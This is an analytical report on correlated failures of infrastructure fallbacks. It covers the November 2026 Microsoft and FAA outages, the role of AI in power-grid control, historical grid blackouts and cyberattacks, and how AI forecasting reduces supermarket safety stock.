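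At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Teams moved from the alternative gateway to the primary one, which also handled Exchange Online, the email service. An unrelated problem had already taken nearly 14% of the primary gateway's capacity out of service. Microsoft said this loss alone would have been harmless. About 15 hours later, US traffic reached its daily peak, and the extra load set off the defect.

When a server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its users to the remaining servers, as it does routinely. If a fraction f of the servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server's load rises to

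1 ÷ (1 − f)

times its normal level. With 14% missing, that is 1.16 times. With half missing it is twice the normal load, and with 80% missing it is five times. Each failure therefore made the next more likely. More than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point, which came in less than two hours, according to the account by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the later incident report, applies the 80% to servers in North America.

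The outage was both a common-cause and a cascading failure. Identical software gave the servers the same weakness, and rerouting triggered it in one server after another. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but a separate fault stopped them from working.

The second gateway was still useful. Microsoft could move Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint off the faulty gateway, and it restored them earlier. It couldn't move Exchange Online, which was down for almost 24 hours. But moving Teams onto the email gateway immediately made Teams and email less independent. A fallback that takes on a failed system's traffic needs enough spare capacity for both when the failure happens.

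IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports disruption at hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services, where some staff used paper records and some operations didn't go ahead. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online reporting. Police chiefs told people with urgent concerns to telephone, so at least one way to reach the police did not depend on Microsoft's email gateway.

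OpenAI and Anthropic each offer a connector that lets their AI models work with a customer's Microsoft 365 data. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that both connectors returned errors during Microsoft's outage. A company that had bought both as insurance could have been unable to reach its email through either one. The rival products failed together because both depended on Microsoft 365. AI didn't cause the outage, which Microsoft attributed to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI".

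Microsoft's planned repairs are mostly meant to make parts of its infrastructure less dependent on each other. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), the company will divide gateway capacity into partitions, shrink the zones that can fail together and change how Teams traffic responds to failures.

### The US flight stop of 13 November 2026

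The next day the FAA stopped flights from taking off across the United States for nearly five hours. Workers had been replacing an old copper telecoms line with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. That work appeared to trigger trouble at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where workers had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier.

The FAA's network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that radio and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The centres are in different places and control different airspace, but all depended on the same network. L3Harris, which runs the network, stabilised it by blocking the two sites.

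L3Harris later said that two types of router were incompatible and that the switch to fibre had made the problem worse. The FAA had not confirmed this when KSL published *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. If the company is right, the failure shows that mixing router types on one network creates a new way to fail, because the routers have to process each other's messages. Using two types is a good precaution when they are on separate networks, where a flaw in one can't reach the other.

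Some radar and radio kept working throughout. Controllers and pilots used what remained to safely land the about 3,500 aircraft that were in the air when the stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Flights that hadn't left could wait on the ground, but a power grid has no equally harmless way to stop serving customers.

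IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the two failures had different technical explanations, though people suspected a common cause because they happened on consecutive days. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

### Shared data

A backup can copy errors from the main system. In January 2023, the FAA's system for sending pilots safety notices failed, and more than 11,300 flights were delayed or canceled. The FAA said staff had damaged a data file by not following procedures. Unnamed people familiar with the review said the file had corrupted both the main system and its backup, according to Moneycontrol's *FAA links computer outage to procedural error*.

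Canada's notice system had an unrelated failure the same day, but Canadian flights continued. Staff there could receive and pass on notices by fax, telephone and radio, which were slower than the computer system but didn't need its database.

Live data can also make many controllers act together. Suppose 10,000 buildings each have an AI controller that decides when to charge a battery, and each controller typically misjudges the right amount by σ = 1 kilowatt. If ρ is the correlation between any two controllers' errors, the typical error in their combined demand is

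σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

where N is the number of controllers. With ρ = 0, most errors cancel out and the total is about 100 kilowatts. With ρ = 1, perhaps because every controller trusts the same wrong forecast, the total is 10,000 kilowatts. Even at ρ = 0.1 it is about 3,200 kilowatts. A grid operator who looked at the controllers one at a time would see the same 1-kilowatt error in all three cases.

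Buying controllers from several companies helps only if the controllers respond differently to the same forecast. Otherwise, an attacker could mislead all of them by corrupting the forecast, without touching their software. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly says that grid modernisation relies on sensor data that attackers could corrupt or interrupt.

### Power, telecoms and AI in a loop

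AI needs electricity and a network connection. If the companies that supply these come to need AI, a failure in AI, electricity or the network can spread to the other two. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this two-way dependence and says that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and protecting communications networks.

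Americans for Responsible Innovation describes in more detail how AI depends on infrastructure. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and losing one of the large transformers that serve them could put a site out of action for months. Traffic from data centres in different places often passes through a few exchange points, and fibre and power lines frequently follow the same route, so one storm can cut both. A utility that loses its connection to a data centre can't use the AI there, even if the data centre has plenty of diesel for its generators.

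Whether a blackout disables an AI tool needed for the repair depends partly on how long the tool's reserve power lasts. For example, a blackout might take 30 hours to repair with an AI planning tool and 120 hours without it. If the tool's data centre has 24 hours of reserve power, operators finish 80% of the work before they lose the tool, and the whole repair takes 48 hours. With 12 hours of reserve, they finish only 40% before losing it, and the repair takes 84 hours. In a blackout short enough for the reserve to outlast the repair, nobody would notice the dependence.

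The loop may be weaker in practice. It requires a utility to use AI that runs somewhere else, for work that people can't do nearly as well without it. CISA and its partners describe mostly small predictive models near the equipment, which could run on the same local reserve power as the rest of the control system. Mukkamala says about 81% of North American utilities use AI-related technologies, but that figure could include billing chatbots, and it doesn't measure how many utilities would have trouble restoring power without a distant data centre.

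### Recovery tools that fail with the system

In January 2023, a Microsoft engineer's command to change one router's address caused routers across the company's wide-area network to recalculate where to send traffic, and they couldn't forward data properly while they did so. The outage also disabled the automatic systems that monitor the network and remove faulty components. Pfister reports in *Analyse* that the last network device was working again by 10:35 German time, but some data was still being lost until 13:43. Many routers had to be restarted manually.

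Cloud services are especially prone to this because customers manage them through the cloud itself. The computers that do the work take instructions from a separate set of systems called the control plane. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), customers of several Azure networking services had intermittent trouble making management changes for almost six hours from 30 September 2026, and some private-connection gateways couldn't retrieve their settings from the control plane. The affected services included firewalls and remote-access connections, which an administrator might need in order to repair other systems.

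Recovery tools can also survive an outage but be unsuited to fixing it. In the November outage, Microsoft's automated repairs were not designed for such a broad failure, and its usual rollback method could not quickly undo a change made months earlier. As soon as servers came back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Engineers had to take them out of service in groups, restart them, install a fix and restart them again before letting users back in.

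CrowdStrike's customers had a simpler version of the problem in 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

An AI agent that diagnoses faults would also be unavailable during an outage if it ran on the cloud that had failed or needed that cloud's login service. Operators can check for this beforehand by disconnecting the supplier in an exercise and trying to restore the service. Reading the supplier's architecture diagram takes less work but may not reveal the dependency, since Microsoft's diagram would presumably have shown barriers between groups of servers.

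### Would separate local systems do better?

Pendleton and colleagues want operators and governments to act early. They compare the adoption of AI to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. They expect AI to displace human labour and leave people fewer chances to intervene, which would make later changes difficult and expensive. The comparison is a persuasive argument against waiting, but it doesn't show how often AI will make a service and its fallback fail together.

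Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. A lead agency could then coordinate companies and share information about threats, and Congress could authorise minimum security standards. The group's main worry is that a few companies with overlapping training data supply the models that everyone else builds on, so damage to one model can spread widely. Better security would probably make each model fail less often, which lowers q. It wouldn't by itself lower β, because a utility could meet every standard and still run both its service and its fallback on the same model. Protecting AI as essential infrastructure could also encourage operators to depend on it more.

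The best counterargument is that local systems also fail, perhaps more often. A large supplier can afford specialists, spare servers and constant monitoring that a small hospital or water company can't. Microsoft noticed its January 2023 network failure within seven minutes. Even the 23 hours and 50 minutes that Exchange Online lost in November 2026 were only 0.27% of a year. A hospital whose own mail server is down for two days a year would have had less downtime with Microsoft, if Microsoft had no other long outage that year.

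This is a good reason to use a large supplier for the main system, but a weaker one for the fallback. Suppose a local system is down 1% of the time and a large supplier's system only 0.1%. Two independent local systems would both be down 0.01% of the time. If the service and its fallback both use the large supplier and always fail together, they would both be down 0.1% of the time, ten times as often as the local pair. To do at least as well as the local pair, they would need a β of about 0.1 or less. An operator could do better than either pair by using the large supplier for the service and an independent local system for the fallback, which would both be down about 0.001% of the time.

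Switching to the large supplier can be sensible for each operator, but if they all switch, the region loses the backup that neighbouring hospitals provide. Suppose 100 hospitals run independent local systems that are each down 1% of the time. On average, one hospital is down at any moment, and its neighbours can take some of its patients. The chance that ten or more are down at once is about 1 in 13 million. If all 100 use the large supplier and fail with it, average downtime falls by 90%, but every hospital is down at once 0.1% of the time, with no neighbours to help. Real local systems aren't fully independent, as the flooded New York hospitals showed, so the true difference is smaller.

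After the failures of November 2026, CISA official Rob Karas said his team had compared recent network outages with the previous 52 weeks and found them "up a little bit", but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). That is decent evidence that the internet had not suddenly become much less reliable. It offers little reassurance about shared failure, though, because a simple count gives a small company's outage the same weight as Microsoft's. Karas called the Microsoft outage and the flight stop "big events". A more useful record would include how many essential services each outage stopped, and how many of their fallbacks stopped as well.

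## Does AI control weaken the power grid's fallbacks?

A power grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. Several kinds of control keep supply and demand balanced, at different speeds. The fastest are inside power stations and substations, where they keep working even if the control centre loses power. AI would weaken the grid's fallbacks most if it were used in these fast local controls.

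### How a grid stays up

Large power stations turn heavy rotors in step with the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If demand exceeds supply, the rotors make up the difference from their own motion and slow down. The frequency then falls at a rate of about

df/dt = f₀ × (shortfall ÷ capacity) ÷ 2H

where f₀ is the normal frequency and H is the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply full output. Suppose an isolated European grid with 30 gigawatts (GW) of plant and an H of 4 seconds loses 1 GW, the output of a large nuclear unit. The frequency falls by about 0.2 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 Hz in five seconds, and at about that point European grids start to cut off customers automatically. No operator could find and fix the problem in that time.

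Governors respond instead. A governor measures a turbine's speed and opens the steam, gas or water valve when the turbine slows. With a typical setting, a 5% fall in frequency would take the turbine from no output to full output, so

extra output = capacity × (fall in frequency ÷ f₀) ÷ 0.05

If all 30 GW of plant had room to produce more, the governors would replace the missing gigawatt once the frequency had fallen by 0.08 Hz. If only a third of it had room, the frequency would fall by 0.25 Hz, which is still harmless. Governors are designed to work independently of the control centre. They need no forecast or network, because every turbine on the grid can measure the same frequency.

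So are protective relays, which measure the current and voltage on a line or machine and open a circuit breaker if the readings look like a fault. They run on the substation's own batteries and typically act within about a tenth of a second. Other relays disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency gets too low, to save the rest of the grid. But relays aren't independent of one another. If many of them have similar settings and measure the same abnormal voltage, they can all disconnect at once.

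The control centre works more slowly. Its computers adjust selected plants every few seconds, and its operators dispatch the rest by telling them when to run and how much to produce. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* notes that operators need timely information to do this. They get it through measurements, communications links and software, so dispatch also depends on the control centre's computers. The usual fallbacks for the control centre are a second control centre and telephone calls to power stations.

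If everything else fails, operators need a black start. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any, so the restart begins with a few that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants with a small diesel generator. Operators use each of these to energise a short stretch of line, start a neighbouring plant and reconnect customers in small blocks. They then join these separately powered areas. A neighbouring grid that still has power can also supply the initial electricity. A black start requires trained people and working telecoms, but not demand forecasts or electricity markets.

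### Where AI works on the grid

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report, describes commercial uses up to mid-2025. Forecasting is the most established use. Utilities already forecast demand and output from wind and solar farms, and machine-learning models often do it more accurately than older statistical methods. One study cited in the report found that combining machine-learning forecasts with live sensor data reduced grid imbalances by up to 30%.

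In control rooms, AI mostly gives advice. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, divides an operator's work into watching the grid, getting an alarm, recalling a similar case, running a simulation and then giving instructions. The laboratory is developing eGridGPT, a language model that helps with these steps. The laboratory, then called NREL, described it as the first research effort to use generative AI in a grid control room. In GridMind, a similar project at Argonne National Laboratory, language models choose and explain strategies but take all their numbers from established engineering software. This helps prevent invented figures, but it wouldn't catch a model that ran the wrong simulation.

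| Deployment or project | What the AI does | Forecasts, recommends or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Entergy Louisiana, a utility | Predicts transformer failures from smart-meter data and reroutes power around trouble | Forecasts and acts |
| California's grid operator, pilot | Searches outage reports and explains their likely effect on the grid | Recommends |
| Southwest Power Pool, a US grid operator, with pilots due from winter 2025–26 | Speeds up studies of how new power plants would affect the grid | Forecasts, for planners |
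| Itron's smart-meter platform | Runs models at the meter to forecast demand, detect faults and improve voltage | Forecasts, and could act |
| Fleet software from GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken | Dispatches batteries and other small devices | Acts |
| eGridGPT and GridMind, research projects | Answer operators' questions and suggest strategies | Recommends |

*The first five rows condense examples from Stewart and colleagues; the right-hand column is an interpretation.*

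Entergy's system is the clearest example of AI acting on the grid. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and over 48,000 outage minutes. These numbers don't isolate the learned model's contribution, because conventional software can also reroute power around a fault. They also count only successes, so they can't provide an estimate of β.

Small utilities are especially likely to share a supplier. Stewart and colleagues report that large utilities can test several AI tools, while small ones tend to buy a finished product and lack the bargaining power to have it changed. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, built a private language model called VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. Using VoltWrite could be safer than sending grid data to a public chatbot, but a flaw in it would affect every cooperative that uses it.

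Fleets of small devices bring AI closest to the fast controls. A company that manages home batteries can charge them when power is cheap and discharge them when the grid is short of power. This makes the fleet a useful reserve, but the grid also has to withstand errors in how the fleet is controlled. Just before the Iberian blackout of April 2025, Spain and Portugal had enough reserve to cover the loss of 2 GW, or two nuclear units, according to EPRI's *Iberian Blackout* (2025), a presentation by a US electricity research institute. A controller that wrongly switched off 400,000 home batteries, each supplying 5 kilowatts, would cause that loss. If it switched them from discharging to charging at the same rate, 200,000 would be enough.

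### RAND's cold week

The US research organisation RAND reports some of the best evidence that AI can strengthen a grid. It simulated a very cold week in Europe and added AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. This more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moves electricity use to cheaper hours also improved reserves but had little effect on prices. AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

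Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) ran the simulation in PyPSA, an open power-system model, as part of their study *The use of AI for improving energy security*. They warn that the limits of their approach may explain why AI outside customers' buildings showed no benefit. They also found that combining several AI applications doesn't necessarily improve security in every respect.

Whether the extra reserve works as a fallback depends on what the operator does with it. Suppose a grid has 104 GW of available plant and 100 GW of demand, which leaves 4 GW in reserve. AI in buildings then cuts demand by 5 GW, raising the reserve to 9 GW. If the AI fails, demand returns to 100 GW and the reserve to 4 GW. But if the owners had closed 5 GW of plant because it no longer seemed necessary, the same failure would leave only 99 GW of plant to meet 100 GW of demand.

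The AI adds a fallback only while the old plant stays available. Closing the plant saves money every day, and the grid's listed reserve stays the same. Like a demand forecast, the AI is more likely to fail in a record cold spell, when the grid needs the reserve most. RAND raises the same concern about disasters in general.

### A simulated grid with too many AI operators

RAND's other finding comes from a simulation by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They adapted an existing model in which some operators generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. Each operator tries to maximise its own payoff, but all of them receive a large penalty if supply and demand don't match. At each turn, one randomly chosen operator can change how much it produces or uses, though random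 network faults sometimes prevent the change.

An operator usually chooses the best option available, but not always. The probability that it chooses option a is

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) ÷ sum of exp(T × u) over all its options

where u is the payoff and T sets how strongly the operator favours high payoffs. If an operator has two options and T × u is 5 lower for the worse one, it will still choose the worse option about 7 times in 1,000 turns.

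Tapia and colleagues gave "AI" operators one of four advantages at a time: considering every possible option, acting more often, suffering fewer network faults or choosing the best option more reliably. They tried each advantage with one, three, six, and about ten and twelve adopters of each type, and also with adopters of only one type. Each combination had 50 runs of 1,000 turns. RAND mentions thousands of simulations, but these combinations add up to about 1,400 runs.

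Only the wider choice of options caused trouble. Operators without it could make only small changes, so their mistakes were small and others could correct them. An AI operator could make a large change by mistake. If it cut output by 300 megawatts and its neighbours could each add only 10 megawatts per turn, they would need 30 turns to replace it, and another AI operator might make a mistake in that time.

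With few adopters, the grid's total payoff rose towards the best possible value and mostly stayed there. As the number of adopters increased, the payoff rose faster, but more runs fell into a much worse state. Tapia and colleagues don't give an exact threshold. They describe the stable case as three adopters of each type in one passage and six in another, and conclude that the grid reached its best state only when AI operators were a minority.

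In the simulation, operators without AI were a stabilising influence because they couldn't do anything drastic. RAND's summary for general readers says these operators struggled to make sense of the AI operators' unexpected moves, but the simulation doesn't include such confusion.

The finding is also less specific to AI than it sounds, because the simulation contains no learned model and uses "AI" as a label for a wider set of options. Tapia and colleagues didn't test operators that have more options and also make fewer mistakes, as a real AI system might. They couldn't fully reproduce the original model's results, and their version leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. The simulation measures economic payoff, so it can't predict how many AI operators would cause a blackout. Its operators make mistakes independently, whereas real operators who bought the same AI model could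 all make the same mistake at once.

Still, the simulation supports limiting the AI to small changes as a precaution. When Tapia and colleagues limited all the operators this way, the grid reached a stable state. The payoff was well below that of the best runs but much higher than in the runs that went wrong. A utility could impose a similar limit with a simple device that caps how fast output can change, regardless of the model's commands. The device should be separate from the model, so that a fault in the model can't remove the limit.

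### The alarm that stalled twice

None of the four grid failures below involved an AI controller. The first came from ordinary software, two were cyberattacks, and one began with a loss of voltage control. They show which fallbacks work when the usual controls fail.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled shortly after 14:14. The US-Canada task force that investigated that day's blackout found that nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had stalled. At 14:41, the server running the program failed, and a standby server automatically took over the program in its stalled state. The standby server failed 13 minutes later.

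Over the next hour, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down without setting off an alarm. Neighbouring companies telephoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no sign of it on their screens. The regional coordinator should have provided a second view, but its own monitoring tool was out of action for most of the afternoon for an unrelated reason. Shortly after 16:05 the failure began to spread, cutting off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Many relays made it worse by disconnecting overloaded lines as if they had faults.

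The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then. That fallback was available, but the operators didn't know they needed it.

An AI assistant that only filters alarms could disable a fallback in the same way, even though it controls nothing. If it left out a critical alarm, the operators would have no reason to act. A standby copy running the same model on the same data would probably leave it out too. The control room could keep a second, much simpler alarm that compares a few measurements with fixed limits and sounds without going through the AI.

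### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. A US government team that later interviewed the companies' staff reported that the attackers also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that connected substations to the control centres, so the companies could not close the breakers remotely.

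Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and customers had power again within hours. The fallback worked because it used almost nothing the attackers had damaged. The breakers still had manual controls, and the companies had enough people nearby who knew how to use them. Remote control took much longer to repair, and the companies were still working with limited capability two months later.

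This is good evidence that manual switching can restore a local network after its software fails. It is weaker evidence that manual switching could end a national blackout, because the transmission grid that supplied these companies still had power, so crews could reconnect customers without having to restart the grid.

### Restarting Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, the whole mainland grid of Spain and Portugal went down. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel on the blackout. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators in Spain. ENTSO-E's board chair had earlier said that nothing pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

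According to EPRI's presentation, Spain and Portugal had plenty of reserves and inertia, the stored motion that slows a fall in frequency. These were fallbacks for a shortage of power, but the trouble began with voltage. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from heise online, explains that operators reduced exports to France and connected more lines in southern Spain to calm oscillations in the grid, which raised the voltage. Generators then disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more to disconnect. Cutting off customers is the standard remedy for low frequency, but it can make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

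The collapse took about 90 seconds, and heise online lists a lack of automation among the reasons it escalated. This supports faster automatic control, since people can't reliably coordinate a response across a country that quickly. Such control doesn't necessarily require AI, because a simple local controller can measure high voltage and correct it without a learned model, much as a governor corrects low frequency.

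Several fallbacks worked. Automatic protection separated the peninsula from the rest of Europe before the failure could spread. Lines from France and Morocco began to supply parts of Spain within about half an hour. Power Peak Digest, citing the panel's earlier factual report, says Spain had eight black-start islands running by 15:30. Portugal had its transmission grid back by 00:22 the next morning, after roughly 12 hours, and Spain by about 04:00, after roughly 15 hours.

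Some black-start plants failed at the first attempt, and some lines repeatedly disconnected during the restart. The restart still succeeded, partly because it had many starting points, including neighbours outside the failed grid. A country with two black-start plants and no working neighbour could tolerate far fewer such failures.

The panel wants operators to test black-start plants every three years, or after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems, according to Digital Substation. If a plant develops a hidden fault with a probability of 5% a year, the average chance that it is broken when needed is roughly

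5% × years between tests ÷ 2

which is 7.5% with a test every three years and 2.5% with one every year. Software makes the second part of the recommendation important. If a utility put a learned model in charge of restarting a plant and its supplier updated the model every month, the utility would have to repeat the test every month or rely on a version that had never started the plant. Keeping the model out of the black-start equipment would be easier.

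### Thirty sites, one way in

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and cold weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The official account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team. Every site used the same make of firewall, which accepted logins from the internet without two-factor authentication. The industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several.

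Once inside, the attackers destroyed the controllers that let the regional network operator monitor and command each site. They loaded corrupted software onto the Hitachi controllers used at most farms and deleted the files on the Mikronika controllers used at others. Buying from two suppliers gave little protection, because both makes still had default login details. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* relays a warning from US agencies that this weakness isn't limited to particular vendors.

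Even a different administrator password helped. Local control-screen computers at some sites had one, and they survived because the attackers tried and failed to guess it.

The farms also had primary and backup communication links, but neither was much use once the controller stopped working. The network operators lost contact with the sites, but the fallback to local operation worked, and the turbines and solar panels kept generating. The attackers had reached only a small part of the Polish grid, and CERT Polska says the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

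However, the attack got close to one of the fast controls. In two cases, the attackers deleted essential files from protective relays, which shut down and couldn't restart. The relays could work without the control centre, but the attackers reached them through a file-transfer service that was on by default.

In August, CERT Polska (2026) announced that a later investigation had found that the attack also hit a second heat and power plant, by a route involving a private mobile network. According to its *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the mobile router at one wind farm met the network operator's requirements, but those requirements didn't cover the router's administration page, and a second cable connected the router to a network behind the compromised firewall.

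The Polish attackers had to break into the sites and attack different devices with different methods. A company that manages a fleet of batteries or solar inverters already has authorised access to all of them, and its software can command each type. A faulty AI model, or an attacker who took over the model, could therefore send a bad command to the whole fleet without any stolen passwords. The local equipment would need its own limits on what it accepts, such as refusing any command that would take it outside a safe range.

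### Which fallbacks AI touches

| Grid fallback | Works without the control centre by design? | Use of AI so far | Planned use that could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors and rotor inertia | Yes | None in the deployments above | Replacing them with batteries that wait for commands from a remote AI |
| Protective relays | Yes, but often reachable over a network | AI fire detection can lead to changed settings or a line being switched off | AI that continually adjusts settings across the grid |
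| Reserves | Partly | AI reduces or shifts demand and dispatches batteries | Closing conventional plant because AI supplies the reserve |
| Operators' manual instructions | No | Forecasts, outage summaries and experimental assistants | AI agents that filter alarms or issue instructions |
| Hand switching by crews | Yes | AI helps decide where to send crews | Removing manual controls or the staff who use them |
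| Black start | Partly | None in the deployments above | AI that plans or runs the restart |

*The assessments are interpretations of the deployments and events in this section.*

AI is already used in managing reserves and in producing the information operators use to decide when a fallback is necessary, but it is barely used in governors or black start. On this evidence, AI has probably not yet done much to weaken the grid's last defences, though commercial products can spread faster than public reports about them.

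Protective relays are the most uncertain case. Stewart and colleagues say Californian utilities use AI to detect fire risk near power lines, and that a warning can trigger changes to protection settings. They also list "autonomous grid control", in which AI would adjust protection as the grid changes, but name only one commercial example, from Google's Tapestry project. They say such high-consequence uses may need hybrid designs with manual fallbacks. That caution seems right, because one model that set thousands of relays could give them all the same wrong setting. Engineers could reduce the risk by limiting the AI to settings they had already tested and having each relay return to a fixed setting if it lost contact.

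AI control of battery fleets could affect the grid's fallbacks more, because batteries may take over work that governors do now. A battery can respond to a fall in frequency faster than a steam turbine can. If each battery measures the frequency itself and follows a fixed rule, the grid keeps a fallback that works without the AI, even if a remote model decides when to charge the battery on ordinary days. The grid loses that fallback if the battery has to wait for the model's command. The two designs would look the same in normal operation, so a grid operator should disconnect a sample of batteries from the communications network, feed them a low-frequency signal and check that they still respond.

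## Does AI planning weaken the fallbacks of food distribution?

A supermarket needs software at every step to get a pot of yoghurt from a warehouse to a customer. A forecasting program predicts how many pots the shop will sell. An ordering program compares the forecast with the shop's stock and sends an order to the warehouse, where another program shows a worker which pallet to pick from. Routing software assigns the pots to a lorry. At the till, a payment system takes the customer's money and records the sale, which goes into the next forecast. AI fits most easily into the first two steps, where it can forecast sales, recommend an order to a manager or place the order itself.

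The main fallback is stock. If a shop's ordering program fails, the shop can keep selling the yoghurt it already has. Even when AI works perfectly, it can weaken this fallback, because better forecasts let a shop hold less stock.

### How a better forecast removes stock

Shops keep safety stock to cover sales above the forecast. The standard formula is

safety stock = z × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of demand over the lead time, which is the wait between placing an order and receiving it. For a shop that orders from a forecast, σ is the typical forecast error over that time. The service factor z sets how often the shop is willing to run out. If errors follow a bell curve, a z of 1.65 means that it runs out before about one delivery in 20.

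Suppose a shop sells 100 pots of yoghurt a day, and its forecast of sales between ordering and delivery is typically wrong by 40 pots. It needs 66 extra pots to limit running out to one delivery in 20. If an AI forecast halves the error to 20 pots, it needs only 33 extra. Customers notice no difference because the shop runs out just as often, and it throws away less.

With the smaller reserve, a shop that misses a delivery has about a third of a day's sales left on average, compared with two thirds before. If the AI forecast fails and staff return to the old method, the typical error goes back to 40 pots while the reserve is still 33, so the shop runs out before about one delivery in five. Every shop using the same forecasting tool would also try to rebuild its stock at the same time, when the warehouse had lost its forecast too.

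A retailer could avoid this by keeping all 66 pots. It would then run out before about one delivery in 2,000 while the AI worked, and one in 20 if the AI failed. But it would have to pay every day for stock that seemed unnecessary, as a grid operator does when it keeps an old power station open.

Actual savings are probably less than half. *Information Sharing In Supply Chains* (2016) cites GlobalNetXchange, a consortium of more than 30 trading partners that began forecasting and restocking jointly. The consortium reported 5 to 20% lower inventory costs and 2 to 12% better availability on the shelf. These figures are self-reported and come from information sharing, not AI, but they show lower stock alongside fuller shelves.

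Safety stock is not meant to cover a long outage. A week without deliveries would take 700 pots, more than ten times the larger reserve. The stock that AI removes would have given staff hours or days to arrange another way of ordering. Once the stock runs out, customers depend on how much food people can order and ship by hand.

### What companies shipped without their ordering systems

Four recent outages give some idea of how much that is. All four were cyberattacks on ordinary business software, not AI model failures, so they are evidence only about how well the fallbacks work. The companies mostly reported sales, which only roughly indicate how much food they moved.

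United Natural Foods (UNFI), a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and other American grocers, discovered a cyberattack on 5 June 2025. UNFI shut down the systems that manage customers' orders, according to The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income*, and Fortune (2025) reported that many stores lacked certain items. On 13 June, UNFI (2025) said the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping again, with manual workarounds where necessary.

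UNFI expected the cyberattack to reduce its sales by $350 million to $400 million, according to Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack*. Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Back to Normal Operations After Cyberattack* reports that the company had sold $8.1 billion of goods in the previous quarter, or about $620 million a week. If the whole loss fell in the first ten days, UNFI maintained a little under 60% of normal sales during that time. If the loss was spread over three weeks, UNFI maintained about 80%. The company also spent $20 million on manual processes and on preventing spoilage, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

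After a cyberattack in April 2025, the UK's Co-op shut down some of its systems to contain the damage. Co-op Group's *Half-year Report* (2025) says manual processing restricted how much it could sell. Food sales fell by 1.6%, and the company estimates they would otherwise have grown by 2.9%. The difference is about £164 million. If that loss was spread over the roughly ten weeks from the attack to the end of the half-year, the shops averaged nearly 90% of normal food sales in that period. Sales in the worst weeks were presumably well below that average.

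The attack also caused shortages in shops run by independent co-operative societies, which bought most of their products through a joint arrangement with the Co-op. But the Co-op's wholesale business, which supplies other convenience stores, was unaffected. It was a useful fallback because it could still take orders and deliver when the main food business couldn't, and it sent about 350,000 cases of stock to 209 of the independent shops. The Co-op gave its own rural "lifeline" stores priority for stock.

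Asahi, the Japanese drinks company, had a longer outage. Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, stopped its ordering systems on 29 September 2025. The company began taking some orders by hand, and *Asahi ships orders manually after cyberattack* (The Star, 2025) relays a report that staff used paper and fax machines. *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* (Best, 2025) says the company was still handling orders and shipments manually in mid-November. *Japan’s Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that it aimed to restore its logistics by February.

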